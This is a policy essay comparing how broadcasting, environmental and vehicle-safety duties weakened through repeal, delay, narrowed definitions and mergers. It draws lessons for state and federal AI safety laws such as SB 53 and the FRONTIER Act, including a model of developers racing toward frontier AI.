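Suppose a licence adds £100 million a year to a company's profits because it comes with scarce frequencies and a prominent place in the channel list. Its duties cost £60 million a year, so the company is £40 million better off with the licence. New channels then take viewers and advertisers, and the licence's value falls to £50 million. The company would now gain £10 million a year by handing it back. The regulator must either drop at least £10 million of duties or risk losing all of them.

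ITV supported this argument with a study it commissioned from Ernst & Young. The study concluded that the licences already cost more than they were worth and that further duties would be commercially unsustainable. ITV removed the amounts from the published version, so outsiders can't check how large the gap was.

ITV's decision to renew its licences for ten years from 2025 casts some doubt on the conclusion, since it would have had little reason to renew if it expected the licences to lose money throughout. The Media Act 2024 may have raised their value again by promising public service broadcasters a prominent place on internet-connected televisions. If so, Parliament could have asked for something in return.

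ITV's stronger point is that Netflix and YouTube compete for the same children but have no duty to provide British programmes. A duty on only some firms in a market puts them at a disadvantage, which grows as the others gain viewers. ITV accepted that the market might be failing to supply British programmes for school-age children, but thought public money was the right remedy. It warned that if Ofcom forced it to spend more on these programmes, it would have to look for savings elsewhere, particularly in regional news.

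### What the comparison with news can settle

ITV kept its news quotas throughout this period, although it faced the same new competitors and the same decline in the value of its licences. Its licence requires 365 hours of national and international news a year, and it still broadcasts news every day. So at least some unprofitable duties could be kept despite those pressures.

The quotas protected hours better than budgets. openDemocracy, citing Ofcom's figures, reported that spending on programmes for the nations and regions had fallen by 32% since 2005, and that ITV had halved its budgets for them. Broadcasters showed more hours of current affairs but spent less on it, and the budget per hour fell by nearly 30%.

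Quotas can also fall. In 2009 Ofcom allowed ITV to cut its regional news services from 17 to nine to save money. It later agreed to lower the BBC's children's quotas too. The minimum for new programmes on CBBC, the BBC's channel for older children, fell from 400 hours a year to 350, and the minimum for children's news fell from 85 hours to 35. Unlike ITV's 2008 cut, a quota reduction requires the company to persuade a regulator, which can refuse or demand something in exchange.

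The comparison cannot show how many children's programmes a quota would have saved, because news has other advantages. It attracts adult viewers, advertisers can promote any food around it, and politicians notice when it disappears. The news quotas may also have worsened the decline in children's programmes, since a company that has to save £20 million and can't cut its news will cut more from unprotected programmes. If every type of programme had kept its quota, ITV might have cut all their budgets, or asked Ofcom to lower every minimum a little.

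In Ofcom's 2024 review, new hours of news and current affairs on the public service channels rose by 1.3% between the two five-year periods compared, while hours of children's programmes fell by 16%. But much of that news comes from the BBC's news and parliamentary channels, so the difference mostly doesn't reflect the effect of quotas on commercial companies.

### The American rule

The United States moved in the opposite direction, from a vague duty to a numerical one. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses stations free of charge, and they must serve the public interest. The Children's Television Act of 1990 required the FCC, when renewing a licence, to consider whether the station had served children's "educational and informational needs". Congress set no minimum number of hours. The FCC at first counted anything that furthered a child's positive development "in any respect",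 including social and emotional development.

Stations took advantage of this wording. In 1992 the Center for Media Education, an advocacy group, examined what stations had told the FCC and found that some had listed *The Jetsons* and *The Flintstones* as educational. One station said that a cartoon in which a space-travelling rabbit fights evil toads was about social responsibility. A station could make such claims without changing its schedule, and the FCC had no clear standard for rejecting them.

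The FCC tightened the rule in 1996. From 1997, a station that averaged three hours a week of "core" educational programmes could expect routine approval of this part of its licence renewal. A station that showed less had to convince the FCC that it had served children in other ways. To count as core, a programme had to have education as a significant purpose and run for at least half an hour in a regular weekly slot between 7 am and 10 pm. Stations also had to label these programmes on air and report them every quarter, so that parents and campaigners could check the claims.

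Most stations then showed the three hours. In 2008, Barbara Wilson, Dale Kunkel and Kristin Drogos studied the programmes for the advocacy group Children Now and found that 59% of stations provided only the minimum. They rated 13% of the programmes as highly educational and 23% as minimally educational, with the rest in between. Children Now supported stronger rules, and any rating of educational value involves judgment. But researchers at the University of Pennsylvania had also found in the late 1990s that roughly a fifth to a quarter of the labelled programmes had little educational value.

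The clearest punishment for a false claim came in 2007. Univision, a Spanish-language broadcaster, had counted a soap opera about twin girls who swap places as educational. It agreed to pay $24 million, then the largest penalty in the FCC's history. Univision had a strong reason to settle because it needed the FCC to approve its sale to new owners. Few stations are in that position, and the FCC very rarely refuses to renew a licence over children's programmes.

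The FCC relaxed the rule in 2019 on the grounds that children could now find programmes elsewhere, much the same reason Ofcom had given a year earlier. Stations may now count programmes from 6 am, include up to 52 hours a year of specials and short items, and move up to a third of the required hours to a secondary channel. They report once a year instead of every quarter. The FCC kept the average of three hours a week. It created that guideline and could drop it without Congress, but the general duty in the 1990 Act would remain.

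Three hours a week is 156 hours a year, compared with ITV's 47 in 2017, but the American total includes repeats and imported programmes. The American rule kept programmes labelled as educational on the air regularly, while the British duty to consult let ITV cut its children's programmes. Neither rule guaranteed new programmes that children would want to watch.

### What carries over to AI developers

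ITV's duty to consult resembles SB 53's rule that a developer may weaken its safety framework if it publishes its reasons, though ITV had to hear a regulator's objection first. A firmer rule would let an official suspend the change until the developer justified it. This would delay some sensible changes, so the rule might apply only when a developer raised a risk threshold or removed a safeguard.

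Television also shows that a quota's effect depends heavily on what counts towards it. A developer could meet a quota for outside tests by repeating old ones, much as Channel 5 could fill its promised hours with repeats. The law would need to place the duty on each developer. If the large developers only had to provide enough safety research between them, one company's research could meet the duty for all of them, as the BBC's children's programmes did for the other broadcasters.

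ITV's argument about affordability applies only partly to AI. AI developers have no protected market to fund their duties, but publishing a framework or reporting an incident costs very little compared with $500 million in revenue, and the state laws cover rival developers on the same terms. The argument is stronger against expensive duties, such as a large research quota, especially if foreign competitors escape them. Children's television did better for a while when the Young Audiences Content Fund paid for it, but that support lasted only three years, so public funding can be as fragile as a quota.

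A reserve power is most useful while the people who would do the work are still there. Ofcom regained the power to set quotas 11 years after ITV closed its children's production unit, and by then much of the audience had also left. A legislature that gave an AI regulator a similar power could attach a trigger to it. For example, if the number of outside tests fell by a third in two years, the regulator would have to set a minimum or publish its reasons for not setting one. The trigger would need a reliable count of tests, which SB 53 does not provide.

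The largest difference is that AI developers hold no scarce licence. ITV needed a licence to broadcast and would have lost its place on the main frequencies without one. A developer needs no permission from California to train or release a model, so the state cannot threaten to withdraw permission, and it has no valuable privilege to offer in exchange for new duties. Ball's safe harbor from lawsuits would create such a privilege, though its value could fall as the value of ITV's licences did. Even a valuable licence is not enough without a specific duty attached. ITV still had its licences in 2008 but refused Ofcom's request because they no longer contained a children's quota.

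## When oversight weakens

In 2003 Parliament passed an Act that ended ITV's quotas for children's programmes, so anyone who followed the debate could see that the duty was being removed. A duty can also lose force while its wording stays the same, and outsiders may then notice only when the output stops.

### Seven ways a duty loses force

| How the duty weakens | What an outsider would see | Safeguard |
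|---|---|---|
| Repeal | A vote, or a published proposal from the agency | A duty in statute, which an agency cannot remove alone |
| Preemption | A federal bill, order or lawsuit aimed at state law | Floor preemption, which leaves stronger state laws standing |
| Narrower definitions | Fewer reports, with no matching fall in the activity | Core definitions in statute, with scheduled review |
| Postponement | A deadline that moves, often more than once | Dates in statute, and a fallback if the agency isn't ready |
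| Budget cuts | Staff losses, late publications, broken reporting systems | Fees from the regulated firms |
| Capture | Officials who come from the firms or leave to join them, and decisions that track the firms' arguments | Several independent enforcers |
| Quiet non-enforcement | Missing reports, but no letters, cases or fines | Automatic publication of who has filed and who hasn't |

The legal form of a duty largely determines how hard the duty is to repeal. Only a legislature can repeal a statute. A federal agency can repeal its own regulation, but it must normally publish a proposal, consider comments and give reasons that a court would uphold. An agency can often change its own orders within weeks.

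When a statute creates a duty, an agency can weaken the details more easily than it can abolish the duty. Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory by statute in 1986, so the EPA cannot abolish it. But in 2006 the EPA let more factories file a short form that left out the amounts they had released. Congress reversed that change in 2009.

Fees make a regulator less dependent on the legislature's yearly budget. New York's Department of Financial Services, which houses the state's AI office, covers most of its costs by charging the banks and insurers it supervises. American drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's review of new medicines since 1992, but Congress must renew the fees every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates with the industry over how quickly it will review drugs. For the first ten years, the FDA could not spend the fees on monitoring drugs after approval.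 Fees may therefore protect the services that firms want, such as quick decisions, better than they protect enforcement.

Separate funding also fails if the officials in charge don't want the money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its budget from the Federal Reserve, which was meant to keep it independent of Congress. In February 2025 its acting director requested no money for the next quarter.

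Capture is the hardest of the seven to recognize, because an official who agrees with a company may simply think the company is right. A recent export-control case is ambiguous in this way. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, recount a New York Times report about Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that buys Nvidia's chips. Commerce Department agents had been investigating Megaspeed for months for suspected smuggling when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce said it had followed proper procedure. Outsiders would have seen the same events whether or not the lawyers had any influence. Commerce restricted exports to Megaspeed in November 2026, after press reports and criticism from Congress.

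### How long compliance keeps paying

The compliance condition in the discussion of penalties describes a single moment, but the chance of punishment can change from year to year. The following figures are illustrative because nobody has measured how quickly enforcement of an AI law declines.

Take the earlier developer, which faces an expected penalty of $60 million (a 5% chance of a $1.2 billion fine) if it skips $20 million of testing. Now suppose the regulator steadily loses staff, so that the chance of punishment falls by 25% a year. After *t* years, the expected penalty in millions of dollars is

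60 × 0.75^*t*

It falls to $45 million after one year and about $25 million after three, even though the maximum fine stays the same. After about 3.8 years it has fallen to $20 million, and from then on the developer saves money by skipping the tests.

A second enforcer, such as a state attorney general alongside a federal agency, lengthens this period. If each independently has a 5% chance of catching a breach, and the developer pays at most one penalty, the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%.

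| Enforcement | Expected penalty at the start | How long compliance pays |
|---|---|---|
| One enforcer, weakening by 25% a year | $60 million | About 3.8 years |
| One enforcer weakening at that rate, with double the fine | $120 million | About 6.2 years |
| Two enforcers, both weakening at that rate | $117 million | About 6.2 years |
| Two enforcers, one weakening and one steady at 5% | $117 million | Indefinitely |

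If both enforcers weaken together, the second adds no more time than doubling the fine would. The second enforcer is valuable mainly because it may stay strong when the first does not. In the last row, the expected penalty never falls below $60 million, however weak the first enforcer becomes. Two offices that depend on the same budget or the same federal law might not give this protection. Rost similarly lists redundancy, diversity and resistance to single points of failure as what institutions in general need to hold up under stress.

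The starting margin matters too. If the chance of punishment falls by a fraction *d* each year, compliance pays for

ln(*pF* ÷ *c*) ÷ −ln(1 − *d*) years

where *p* is now the chance of punishment at the start. In the earlier example of posting a cheap document, the expected penalty was only 1.25 times the cost. With the same 25% decline, the firm would have a reason to stop posting it after about nine months.

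Real developers would not follow the curve so closely. Some would keep complying from habit, and others would be slow to notice that the regulator had weakened. A developer might also stop complying before the regulator weakens. If a case takes four years to reach a penalty, the developer's decision depends on how strong it expects enforcement to be during those years.

### Greenhouse gas reports that have not arrived

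The federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program shows how postponing a duty can achieve much of what repealing it would. Holland & Hart's *EPA Proposes Sweeping Rollback Of Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2025) describes a duty on 47 categories of large emitters, fuel and gas suppliers, and carbon dioxide injection sites to measure and report their emissions every year. More than 8,000 of them report. The EPA created the programme by regulation about 15 years ago, under its general powers in the Clean Air Act.

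In September 2025 the EPA proposed to drop 46 of the 47 categories, with 2024 as their last reporting year. Companies in the remaining category, part of the oil and gas industry, would not report again until 2034. The EPA would also remove its software for receiving the reports and end the duty to keep records, which would make the programme harder for a later government to revive. The agency predicted that companies would save $2.4 billion over ten years, or about $30,000 a year for each reporting facility.

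More than a year later, the EPA has not repealed anything, but it has twice delayed the deadline for reporting 2025 emissions, from March 31 to October 30, 2026, and then to March 10, 2027. According to National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again* (2026), the EPA made the second change without asking for comments first, and two environmental groups sued eight days later. The agency said it needed time to consider more than 50,000 comments on the proposed repeal and that its reporting software wasn't ready. It had also lost nearly a quarter of its staff since January 2025 and overhauled the office that runs the programme.

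Companies therefore still owe the reports, but the public has none for 2025. Reports on 2026 emissions are due only three weeks after the new deadline, so the EPA will soon have to collect two years of data, postpone again or finish the repeal. A fallback clause could have avoided much of the delay by requiring companies to publish their own figures if the agency couldn't receive them. Colorado, which had relied on the EPA's software for its state programme, wrote its own reporting forms and kept its October deadline.

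Other state programmes are still running, but some depend on the federal rules. National Law Review's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* (2026) finds that at least nine refer to them. New Jersey's rule for gas utilities borrows the federal measurement methods without fixing a version, so it could become obsolete if the EPA repealed them. California's rule specifies the version by date, so it would survive. If a state AI law borrowed a federal standard, legislators could protect the law by specifying the standard's version by date.

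New York created its own programme partly in case the federal one ended. The state has since announced that it won't enforce the June 2027 deadline until the end of that year, while it revises the rules. This is also non-enforcement, but it is public and has an end date.

### Crash reports from automated vehicles

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, kept a reporting duty in 2025 but narrowed it. Since 2021 it has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, which drive the vehicle themselves, or "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver supervises. Transportation Today's *NHTSA requires manufacturers to report automated driving systems crashes* describes the original terms, and a 2026 Federal Register notice summarizes most of the later changes.

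| | Earlier terms | Since June 16, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Most serious crashes | Report within one day | Report within five days |
| Minor crashes of automated driving systems | Report any property damage | Report only property damage above a threshold |
| Crash with a Level 2 system after which a vehicle needs towing | Report | No report on that ground alone |
| Crash that involves several companies | Each company reports | One report, unless others have different information |
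| Month without a crash | Report that there were none | No report |

When the new administration began, some speculated that NHTSA would abolish the order. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* concludes that the order kept its basic structure but now imposes significantly lighter duties. Some of the changes seem sensible, since a second company's report of the same facts about a crash adds little, and a report on the fifth day may be more accurate than one on the first.

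Ending the monthly report weakens enforcement more than it appears to. When a company reported no crashes, NHTSA could check the claim and punish the company if it was false. Now a company that files nothing may have had no crashes or may have failed to report them. Outsiders have the same problem with AI incident reports, and California's SB 53 doesn't require developers to confirm that they have had no incidents.

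NHTSA still publishes crash data, but the figures are harder to compare over time. NHTSA says its charts now sort crashes by the system in use just before the crash instead of by the equipment on the vehicle. The agency is also correcting reports in which companies confused the two kinds of system. A fall in reported crashes after June 2025 could reflect safer vehicles, less driving or the new reporting terms.

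The duty to report crashes to NHTSA still rests on an order. An earlier version of the order was due to expire in April 2026, and NHTSA had planned to make the duty a permanent regulation, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements*. In 2026, NHTSA was instead filing paperwork to renew the amended order. It had issued the amendment on April 24, 2025, and the change took effect 53 days later. By comparison, the EPA's attempt to repeal a regulation has already taken more than a year.

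In June 2026, NHTSA also withdrew its proposal for a voluntary programme on the safety and transparency of automated vehicles, giving up a potential source of information (Mondaq, *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

### Federal pressure on state AI laws

Congress has so far declined to displace state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also directed the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered "onerous", according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*. States with such laws would lose access to part of a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme.

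The order did not itself cancel any state law. *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025) argues that a president cannot displace state law by executive order alone. Butler runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that opposes preemption, but this is the ordinary constitutional position. An order can direct federal officials to sue a state or withhold money where Congress has allowed it, but a court must still decide whether the state law is valid.

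In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override some state AI laws where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

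Federal pressure can help stop a state bill without a court ruling. Utah's HB 286 would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without opposition. In February 2026 the White House wrote to a state Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) credits the letter with helping to stop it. If nobody had published the letter, the bill would have looked to outsiders like an ordinary one that lost support.

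### Retreat in Colorado and delay in Europe

Colorado weakened its AI law before a court could rule on it. The 2024 AI Act covered systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It would have required companies to assess their systems' effects and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The legislature first postponed the Act from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires notices.

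EPIC complained that the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements". The law keeps the duty to give notice, which is cheaper to meet because a company can tell a job applicant that it used AI without finding out whether the system treats applicants fairly. The lawsuits probably contributed to the change, but they can't fully explain it, because Polis already had doubts about the original Act when he signed it in 2024 and had asked legislators to revise it.

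The EU has postponed part of its AI Act. Duties on high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and lending, were due to apply from August 2026, and from August 2027 for AI built into certain regulated products. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved these dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, respectively. There was a practical case for waiting, because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were not ready. But when a law depends on unfinished standards, its opponents can also cite them as a respectable reason for delay.

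The EU did not delay its duties on general-purpose models. The EPA could move its deadline alone, but the EU wrote the new dates for the duties it did delay into the law itself, so a further delay would need another amendment, approved by the European Parliament and the member states.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main attempt in Congress to settle the question has changed considerably since June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill. That draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, but the text did not distinguish federalizing those laws from preempting them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

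The federal duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). To end them, opponents would have needed only to block the renewal vote. States could presumably have enforced their own laws again, but their AI offices might have lost most of their staff by then. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the freeze on state laws.

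The sponsors split the draft into 11 bills (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets. The word "new" might still have let a court spare existing duties.

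In several respects the July bill would have replaced these state laws with stronger duties:

- Developers would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face attack would almost certainly have qualified.
- Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. A developer that skipped a required $20 million assessment for a year could owe up to $365 million, so a 5.5% chance of the full fine would be enough to make compliance cheaper.
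- A federal official would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which SB 53 leaves largely to developers.
- The largest developers would need a licensed verification organization with access to unredacted records at any time.
- The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

State attorneys general could also opt in to receive reports and seek fines, so the bill would have created several enforcers.

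The bill's weakness was that nearly everything depended on one new official. An under secretary chosen by the Secretary of Commerce would write the minimum requirements, license the verifiers and receive the incident reports. If those requirements were weak, even energetic enforcement by the 50 state attorneys general could achieve little, because no state could demand more. *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*, a statement by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), adds that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

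Coverage could also shrink over time. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires the under secretary to review the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending at least every two years, but allows only increases. If better methods let a developer train an equally dangerous model with half the computing power, the model could fall below the threshold, and only Congress could restore coverage.

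On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would use floor preemption, which overrides state laws weaker than the federal law but keeps those that protect the public more. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had not released the full text.

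If federal law set only a floor, a captured or underfunded federal office would no longer determine the extent of every developer's duties. California could keep its own duty and its own enforcer, like the steady second enforcer in the illustration. But courts would have to decide when a state law is more protective than the federal one. Suppose federal law required developers to report any loss of control within ten days, while a state required a report within three days but only if someone was hurt. The state law would be stricter on timing but narrower in scope. If courts compared the laws provision by provision, the state could keep its three-day deadline for incidents that caused injuries, and the federal rule would cover the rest.

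The technology industry objects that a floor still leaves companies with different rules in different states. Keith reports that Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA wants one national standard and argues that inconsistent rules are hardest on small businesses. Developers do usually build one model for the whole country, but the three state frontier laws are nearly identical, and their heaviest duties don't apply to small companies.

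CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is weak evidence of what safety reports from a handful of developers would cost.

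### What the midterm results changed

In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a 56–44 majority in the Senate. When the new Congress meets in January, a bill that only bars state safety laws will need many Democratic votes to pass. The leading Democrat on the issue now supports a federal floor, meaning a minimum standard that states can exceed.

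A strong federal law may not be close. Democrats will be four votes short of the 60 usually needed to end debate in the Senate, and well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects bipartisan support in some areas but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain. At a December panel, Butler and Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's HB 286, doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within a year. Unless the FRONTIER Act passes before the current Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

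In 2027, the state laws will most likely stay in force while the administration keeps challenging them. The election left the executive order and the Justice Department's task force in place, but it gave Democrats control of congressional committees, which can demand documents and question officials in public. That makes it harder for federal agencies to hide non-enforcement.

Democrats also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and won attorney general's offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. More states may now pass frontier laws or help to enforce a federal one. However, party does not reliably predict support for such laws. The governor who signed Colorado's weaker law is a Democrat. Four months after the White House attacked his bill, Fiefia beat a sitting Republican state senator by more than two to one.

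### Locking a duty in or keeping it adaptable

Legislators who create a duty know they can't watch every decision an agency makes, and their successors may have other aims. *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1987) argues that legislators use procedure to deal with both problems. A legislature can make the agency announce its plans, hear the people affected and support its decision with evidence. Supporters of the law then learn about a change while they can still oppose it. The legislature can also choose who gets a hearing and who must prove what, which gives the groups behind the original law a lasting advantage.

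The two reporting programmes fit this argument fairly well. The EPA had to consult on its proposed repeal, received more than 50,000 comments and still hasn't decided, whereas NHTSA changed its order in under two months. But the EPA then delayed a year's reports without consulting anyone. Procedural protection therefore needs to cover postponements and changes of definition as well as repeal.

Procedural requirements also slow improvements to the rules. An agency that wanted to add a newly discovered danger to the list of reportable AI incidents would face the same notices, comments and lawsuits as one that wanted to shorten the list. Large developers can afford to take part in every consultation, but most of the people at risk will never know that one is taking place.

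Patashnik (2008), in *Reforms at Risk*, puts less weight on procedure. He followed major American reforms after they became law and found that the lasting ones had changed the interests and institutions around them. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it also arranged to abolish the board that had set fares. Airlines rebuilt their routes and businesses around competition, and few could gain from a return to regulation. The 1986 tax reform removed many special tax breaks, but lobbyists still had the same reasons to seek new ones and Congress still had the same power to grant them, which later Congresses did.

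On this view, a reporting duty lasts if enough people depend on the reports. Some businesses, for example, asked the EPA to keep at least part of the greenhouse gas programme because they used its data to satisfy foreign governments or to show that their products were relatively clean. A Republican senator from North Dakota joined a Democrat in urging the agency to withdraw the repeal. This support hasn't saved the programme, but it is probably one reason the EPA has hesitated.

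AI safety reports could gain users if insurers set premiums from incident data, or if large customers refused to buy models without an audit. Licensed auditors would have a direct interest in keeping the audits. Because they might defend expensive audits even if the public learned nothing from them, strong support for a duty does not necessarily mean it is useful.

A statute could lock in the parts that opponents are most likely to weaken quietly: who owes reports, when they are due, whether the public sees them and who can enforce them. The regulator could then update the tests and technical thresholds on a schedule. Locking in every detail would be a mistake for AI. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident may already have missed the Hugging Face attack, and making it hard to change would preserve that gap.

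What happens to the duties if legislators do nothing matters as much as the schedule. The June draft would have ended them unless Congress acted, while a scheduled review like California's leaves them in force unless the Legislature changes them. The review should also be able to widen coverage, which the FRONTIER Act's two-yearly review could not do. A regulator might be allowed to raise or lower a threshold after consultation, while dropping a whole category of report would require a legislative vote.

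## When firms merge or the market narrows

Mergers and exits can weaken a duty by leaving the regulator with fewer firms to supervise, even if it keeps its staff, budget and powers. After ITV's regional licences came under one company, for example, a single board set most of the network's children's budget. But having fewer firms can also make a duty easier to enforce and cheaper to meet.

### What changes with fewer firms

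Regulators learn a lot by comparing firms. If four of five developers report that outside testers broke through their safeguards and the fifth reports no problems, an official knows which one to question. If there are only two developers and their reports differ, the official can't tell which one is unusual.

A developer that dominates the industry also has more bargaining power. It employs many of the experts a regulator would want to consult, and it can afford years of litigation. Punishing it may also hurt the public. If a state's hospitals and agencies all run on one developer's model, an order to suspend that model would disrupt all of them at once. SB 53 doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. The more the federal government depends on one supplier, the more easily that supplier could negotiate such a contract.

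On the other hand, an office with 20 inspectors can assign four to each of five developers, or ten to each of two. New York's AI office would also keep its funding, because the New York State Senate's text makes large developers share the full cost of administering the RAISE Act. If the office cost $10 million a year and the developers paid equal shares, each of five would pay $2 million and each of two would pay $5 million. The larger share would give the two more reason to lobby for a smaller office.

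A larger firm may also do more research even without a legal duty. If three of the five developers in the earlier example merged, the $10 million study would save the new company $12 million, so it would pay for the whole study, though it might still keep the results secret.

### Whether fewer developers would race less

Competition can also make developers less cautious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers who delay a release for more testing may lose market share to less careful rivals. A merger that removed a rival might therefore give the remaining developers more time for safety work.

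*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies this argument. The model covers the same dangerous period as Gan's work on research quotas. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any developer destroys every developer's business. If there is no catastrophe, each developer keeps an ordinary business and one also wins a commercial prize. Developers that finish early are more likely to win it.

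Delay can reduce the danger because researchers learn more about safety before the most capable models arrive. Gan calls the reduction from one more month of delay the value of a month, *V*. A developer accepts the extra month if

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

and otherwise goes faster. *N* is the number of developers, and *r* is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much a developer loses by waiting a month for its money. *κ* measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning the prize, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the developers have at stake.

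With three developers, Gan sets *r* at 0.25% and *π* at one half. *κ* is 0.075, so a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. The right-hand side is then about 8.3%:

- *Nr* contributes 0.75%. A developer that waits removes only its own third of the danger but bears the full cost of its delay.
- The other term contributes 7.5%, because a developer that waits gives its rivals a head start.

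A rule that slowed all three together would reduce the danger from all of them and give none a head start. As a group, they would accept an extra month whenever *V* was at least *r* (0.25%).

| Developers | Value of a month needed to accept delay | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
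| Two, racing | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four, racing | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A single developer behaves as if it were under the common rule, because it has no rival to beat and all the danger comes from its own models. But the table supports a rule more strongly than a merger. Going from three developers to two reduces the chance of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, while the common rule reduces it by 69 points and keeps all three in business. Restraint by one developer achieves much less than the rule. If only one of the three adopted the slow pace, the others would slow only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would be 57%.

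In the model, if every developer also has to devote at least 25% of its computing power to safety research, the chance of catastrophe is 53.6% when they race and 4.1% under a common rule. Most of that gap comes from the limit on capability research, since under the common rule the risk is only 5.8% even with a 5% safety share. Racing also wastes some of the extra safety work, because developers have less reason to wait when progress is less dangerous, and they raise their capability share from 50% to 75%. A minimum for safety research would therefore work better alongside a limit on capability research.

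### What the racing model leaves out

The 75% starting risk is an assumption, as in Gan's work on research quotas. Gan also chose *κ* to make three developers race at 50%, so the model is not evidence that real developers race this hard. If the starting risk is 25%, the common rule reduces it to 3.8%, a much smaller gain. If safety researchers learned nothing from extra time, even the common rule would not slow development.

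The model may also make mergers look better than they are. Each developer in it has its own computing power, so going from three developers to two means one closes and its chips disappear. In a real merger, the buyer keeps the chips. By Gan's equations, a developer with twice the computing power and the same 50% research share would finish in about 14 months instead of 18.

More importantly, the model has no regulator. A lone developer there slows down to protect its own business and ignores everyone else's losses. The model also omits the developer's power to delay rules, resist inspections or persuade officials that the country can't do without it. It leaves out foreign rivals too, and a company with no competitor at home might still race against them.

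Reporting duties could help even if only two firms remained, because reliable public reports would make it harder for firms to hide their capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can pause when their models get too far ahead of safety research. The leader waits until either safety research or its rival catches up. When the danger is low, the firms can't sustain a lasting joint pause, and they may still race at almost any rate of safety progress. According to Gan's account of their work, pauses are also harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities.

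### Local news after a takeover

American local television shows how a new owner can change what the public receives without breaking any rule. In September 2017 Sinclair, one of the country's largest station owners, bought a small group of stations from Bonten Media. Martin and McCrain (2019), in *Local News and National Politics*, analysed that year's news transcripts from 743 stations. They compared changes at the stations Sinclair bought with changes at other stations in the same markets, which covered the same local events.

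After the purchase, the share of news time devoted to national politics rose by about three percentage points, roughly a quarter of its usual level. Much of that time had previously gone to local politics. The coverage also became more conservative. Viewing fell slightly, so the change does not seem to have been a response to what viewers wanted. A national story costs less per station because one newsroom can supply it to many stations.

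The study covers one owner with well-known political views, and only a few months after the sale, so other mergers may have different effects. The stations kept their licences and their general duty to serve the public interest, but no rule set a minimum for local political coverage, so Sinclair could cut it and remain in compliance. An AI company that bought a rival could similarly replace a detailed safety report on the rival's model with a standard group-wide report, as long as the new one covered the topics SB 53 lists.

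### The 1956 Bell decree

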